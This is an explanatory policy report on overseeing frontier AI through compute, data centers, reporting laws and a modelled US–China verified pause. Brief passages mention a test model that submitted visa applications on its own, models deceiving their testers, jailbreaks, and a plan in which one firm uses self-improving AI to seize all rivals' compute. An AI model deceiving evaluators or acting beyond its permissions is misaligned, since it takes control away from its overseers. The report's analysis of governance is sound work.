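Governments can oversee AI development only if officials can find and check some part of it, and data centers are much harder to hide than programs. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and only a few make most of the advanced processors and memory. The largest sites need permits, draw as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images.

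### What officials can learn from outside

Local boards and utilities can attach conditions to a site before construction starts. Chipmakers know who bought their products, and a government can require a license to export chips. Cloud companies know who rents their machines, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the machines they use, so a handful of cloud companies could warn a regulator about any customer assembling enough chips for a very large training run. They might be reluctant, since their biggest customers account for much of their contracted revenue and some cloud companies own shares in those customers.

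In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and any cluster able to do 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A site with about 84 megawatts of the chips now in use would reach the cluster reporting threshold, so the gigawatt sites exceed it more than tenfold.

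Governments can learn little about the work inside a data center from its exterior. A one-gigawatt site running at 25% of its peak speed could complete about 90 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, or it could spend the year selecting advertisements, and its cooling equipment would look the same in satellite images. Power records show how heavily the machines are used, but not whether a new model deceives its testers or whether someone has stolen its weights.

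Watching only the giant sites would also miss many of the training runs that current laws cover. A developer needs surprisingly little hardware if it spreads a run over nine months, about the longest that makes economic sense.

| Size of training run | H100-equivalents needed for nine months | Server power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,700 | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 17,000 | 14 megawatts |
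| 10²⁷ FLOP | 171,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.7 million | 1.4 gigawatts |

*Calculated at 25% of peak speed and 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt.*

A 14-megawatt facility does not stand out in satellite pictures, so they are most useful for finding training runs about a hundred times larger than the American legal threshold. For smaller runs, officials depend on developers' reports, records from chip sellers and cloud companies, or inspectors inside the facilities.

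### Rules that use compute and revenue

Four laws apply to developers of the most capable models. Each uses compute, revenue or both to decide who has to comply.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect against theft, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
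| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties for those above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
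| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |

New York has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers. The audits fill an obvious gap in the other two state laws, which rely largely on companies to describe their own safety practices.

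A model that crosses the European threshold is only presumed to be dangerous. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks but can argue that the model isn't dangerous. The Commission can add a smaller model to the list if it seems dangerous enough, and it can restrict a model or make the provider withdraw it. The California and New York laws mainly require disclosure, and neither stops a developer from training a model of any size.

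California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are trivial for the companies. The model in an earlier example, which brings in an extra $24 billion a year, would earn $1 million in about 22 minutes. The EU can fine a provider 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, with revenue of about $500 billion a year, the maximum would be around $15 billion. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, it would be $1.5 billion, which is less than the $2.8 billion that a six-week delay costs in that earlier example.

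A small fine can still matter if it is publicized. A published framework also lets employees, customers and courts compare what the company did with what it promised in writing.

### What it costs to cross a threshold

At the rental prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $170–340 million. A company that owns its machines pays less:

1. At 25% of peak speed, the run takes about 112 million H100-hours.
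2. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. Divided among 1.2 million H100-equivalents, that is about $7,100 each, or 81 cents an hour.
3. So 112 million hours cost about $91 million, provided the machines are never idle.

A run at the European threshold costs a tenth as much, $9 million for an owner or $17–34 million for a renter.

Each year, these prices fall and chips give about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, so more companies can afford to exceed a fixed compute threshold. But algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, so a model of a given ability needs less compute and may fall below the threshold.

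| Year | Owner's cost of 10²⁶ FLOP | Compute to match a 2026 model that took 10²⁶ FLOP | Owner's cost of matching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $91 million | 10²⁶ FLOP | $91 million |
| 2028 | $46 million | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $3.8 million |
| 2030 | $24 million | 7 × 10²³ FLOP | $160,000 |

On these assumptions, by 2028 a developer could match a model that all these laws were written to cover while using less compute than even the European threshold. But the estimate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. If algorithms only doubled in efficiency each year, matching the 2026 model in 2028 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold but only a quarter of the American one.

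The right training-compute threshold depends on which danger the law is meant to address. If the danger comes from abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. Those would use around 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2028 if the recent trend continued, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would then be too low. If the danger is that an AI can help someone make a virus, it remains when such models take less compute to train, so the threshold would have to fall, and a single threshold therefore cannot address both dangers.

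The revenue test partly solves this problem by exempting universities and small companies as compute gets cheaper. But it would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Sutskever left OpenAI and in 2024 started Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing before its first product, a superintelligence.

Training compute totals also leave out the extra computation a finished model uses to work through each problem. And a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, giving it some of the large model's ability without repeating the large training run.

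### A federal test based on ability

The federal government has tried a different trigger for oversight, based on how well AI models can attack and defend computers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on June 2, told agencies to develop classified tests of this ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

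Testing what a model can do avoids the problem with using FLOP, because a model that can break into banks' computer systems fails the test however little computing went into training it. But a model can be tested only after it is built, and the order's tests cover only computer security. The order's 30-day period is also counted back from the model's release to outsiders. A developer could use a new model in its own research for months before then, and that internal use is where AI would start to speed up AI development.

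Participation is voluntary. The order says the relevant section cannot be read as creating mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without existing statutory authority or a new law. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

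Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary." On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, ending public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that companies now need the president's permission to release their best models.

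The sequence suggests that a developer would be unwise to refuse, though one episode doesn't show how officials will treat every later model. The legal basis also looks weak. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, export-control law is a strained fit, and the Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on its control list.

Outsiders can't judge the framework itself because the government hasn't published it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, called it secretive in August. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not tell which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces represent one critic's view. Even so, secrecy is easier to defend for the tests than for the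 rules, because publishing the tests could help attackers or help developers train models to pass them, while publishing the rules would mostly let people see whether officials apply them evenly.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The September 29 accord calls for developers of frontier models to have four layers of checks. According to Mascellino, these are controls on each model during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from breaking into other systems.

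Auditors and independent directors are effective in company accounting because the law punishes false accounts, but no law backs this accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu notes that it mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. If a signatory ignored its auditor, the board could dismiss the managers, but at Meta one shareholder controls the board's election. Amazon and Microsoft, the largest and third-largest spenders on data centers in 2026, are not among the six signatories.

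Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, CBS News reported. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter. The force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Counted from that day, the period ends on February 12, 2027.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the force's first tasks. Emil Michael, a defense official, will build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The president's science advisers will report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will lead a working group on the accord. The force's first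 case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

The force's leaders told companies, in a warning that Stan quotes, that they would not accept late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a machine-generated news summary, describes this as a mandatory reporting rule from October 9 but says the penalties are unclear. Stan reports that the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Because the warning states no legal basis or penalty, it is best understood as pressure, which can be strong when it comes from an administration that has already taken a company's models off the market. Developers' legal duties to report incidents still come from the states and the EU.

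### Bills to halt construction or training

Some lawmakers want to control AI by restricting data centers. In March 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes national safeguards, including on safety. The bill goes further than residents' opposition to particular sites.

A construction halt would be easy to enforce, because nobody can build a gigawatt site in secret. But it would stop a data center meant for hospital records along with one meant for training, if both used AI chips, and companies could build in other countries. It would also not affect existing machines. The sites that Epoch AI tracks had 15.7 gigawatts of servers in November, enough each year for nearly 1,500 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The halt would mostly affect training runs planned for 2028 and later, which might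 be too late if AI were already improving itself on existing chips.

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of an AI model that could cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The bill would also require at least two independent safety assessments a year. 龙 reports in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路* that Zuckerberg and Huang oppose such rules as too heavy a burden on new developers. The bill is better targeted than a construction halt, but officials would have to predict the damage, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake would dispute the prediction in court.

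### The three paths Altman described

In mid-October Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals for developing superintelligence safely. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported this, citing two people who knew what he had said. The other published accounts repeat that report, so they don't confirm it independently.

Altman favors an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) describes a version in which developers would keep doing research, but a model that crossed a set level of ability would have to pass inspections and meet safety rules. He and two colleagues had already proposed such an agency in 2023, one that could inspect systems, require audits, and track computing power and energy use.

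Sam Altman called another option the "Demis plan", after an idea Demis Hassabis had about ten years ago. The main AI companies would merge or pool their work in a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, which would supply new models to the countries taking part. In the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one company reaches recursive self-improvement first and uses the resulting wealth to take computing power away from everyone else. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes the phrase "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman said this plan was obviously bad and he included it only for completeness. According to 龙, some employees took the name as a dig at Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some of its leading figures.

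All three depend on infrastructure. Inspectors would start by counting chips, a merged laboratory would need to control most of them, and a single company could shut out its rivals only if they had nowhere else to get computing power. One weakness of the IAEA comparison is that uranium has few uses and leaves physical traces, whereas an AI chip has thousands of uses and keeps no lasting record of its calculations unless designed to. The IAEA also can't punish a country that cheats. It reports to the UN Security Council, where the US and China both have vetoes.

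Altman said OpenAI would need to decide within a year which path to push for, but couldn't give up ground to competitors in the meantime. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published later, on November 30, he and Brockman wrote of a need "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such a limit would require a measure of capability, and nobody has yet agreed on one.

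OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a private Standards Authority for Frontier AI, due in late 2026 or early 2027. It would support the evaluators embedded in each company and set rules for reporting incidents. The companies still disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others.

### A verified pause between the US and China

Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal summarized in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), describes inspections in more detail. The US and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would keep developing AI until 2035, pause when it reached the level of the top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its compute and open its research to the other. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and training could take place only in audited clusters.

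The plan's worked example, which relies on its designers' judgments rather than measurements, shows why they want so much time. In the example, AI developed at full speed goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring developers to show that each step is safe cuts that chance to about 40%.

A pause is only as good as each country's confidence that it could respond if the other cheated. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a country would have. One country leads and the other follows. The follower improves through its own research, at speed *a*, and by picking up the leader's methods, which closes a share δ of the gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up after

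T = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ months.

A follower has less left to copy as it closes the gap, so a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its original lead. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up.

During a pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. A follower that started cheating a year into the pause would therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that cheated from the first day. The time a cheating follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

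Inspections have to deter cheating within this shrinking window, and they cost money. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. If inspectors find a secret program at an average rate of *m* a month, a cheater escapes notice for *w* months with probability e^(−mw). If the inspectors find it in time, both countries go back to racing. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

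3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

This holds when the chance of escape is 68% or less, which requires *m* × *w* to be at least 0.383. Monitoring at rate *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Pausing yields a payoff only 1.5 higher than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 a month. At that rate, the window *w* must be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below this after 18.9 months, and from then on the countries would rather race than accept enough inspections to keep the pause.

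### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, and the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The date moves easily when a single input is changed.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
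| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart after a finding | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

*Source: Gan.*

The 31.8-month figure is limited by the length of the pause. The example runs for 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheater would have too little time left to catch up. Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

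The assumed doubling of compute every six months seems too fast for a whole country. OpenAI's compute has grown at about that rate, or fourfold a year, but worldwide output of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If a country's total compute grew at the slower rate, a rough scaling of Gan's results would put the date a little over two years into the pause.

The example is also too hopeful because it assumes a freeze once AI can automate machine learning engineering, while Plan A would freeze AI at the level of top experts. In Gan's equations, the best AI in the model makes research ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute, so a cheater starting from a higher level would need much less time.

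The standard for inspections is also low. Inspections that leave a cheater a 68% chance of success can deter a country that behaves exactly as the payoffs assume, but few governments would stake their security on that. Cutting the chance to 10% on the first day would require 0.19 findings a month. This would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains by cooperating.

More fundamentally, the model treats a follower that passes the frozen leader as the winner. In Gan's simulation, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. If reaching it first is what counts, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. Overtaking the leader during the pause matters only if a temporary lead is enough, for instance because a country could use it to disable the other country's computers.

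The benefit of the pause depends just as much on whether the first country to finish can somehow end the danger from the other's AI. If it can, a 24-month pause leaves a 7% chance of global catastrophe. If it can't, the chance is 79%, almost the same as the 80% in an open race.

The payoffs are also based on milder risks than those in the AI Futures Project's scenario, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe. At that level, a country that caught the other cheating would at first be better off waiting than racing, so its threat to resume racing would not be credible. Cooperation would then work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after some safety research has made a race more survivable. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the countries gain less from pausing, and the agreement fails almost immediately at the baseline monitoring cost.

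In the model, a cheater needs less time as the years pass only because compute keeps growing. If the two countries also agreed to stop adding AI chips, a cheater would need at least as long in the third year as in the first. Inspectors could check such a limit more easily than a ban on certain kinds of research, because they would look for new buildings, power lines and chip shipments. But the limit would cost the companies far more, because it would also stop them from adding computers to serve their customers.
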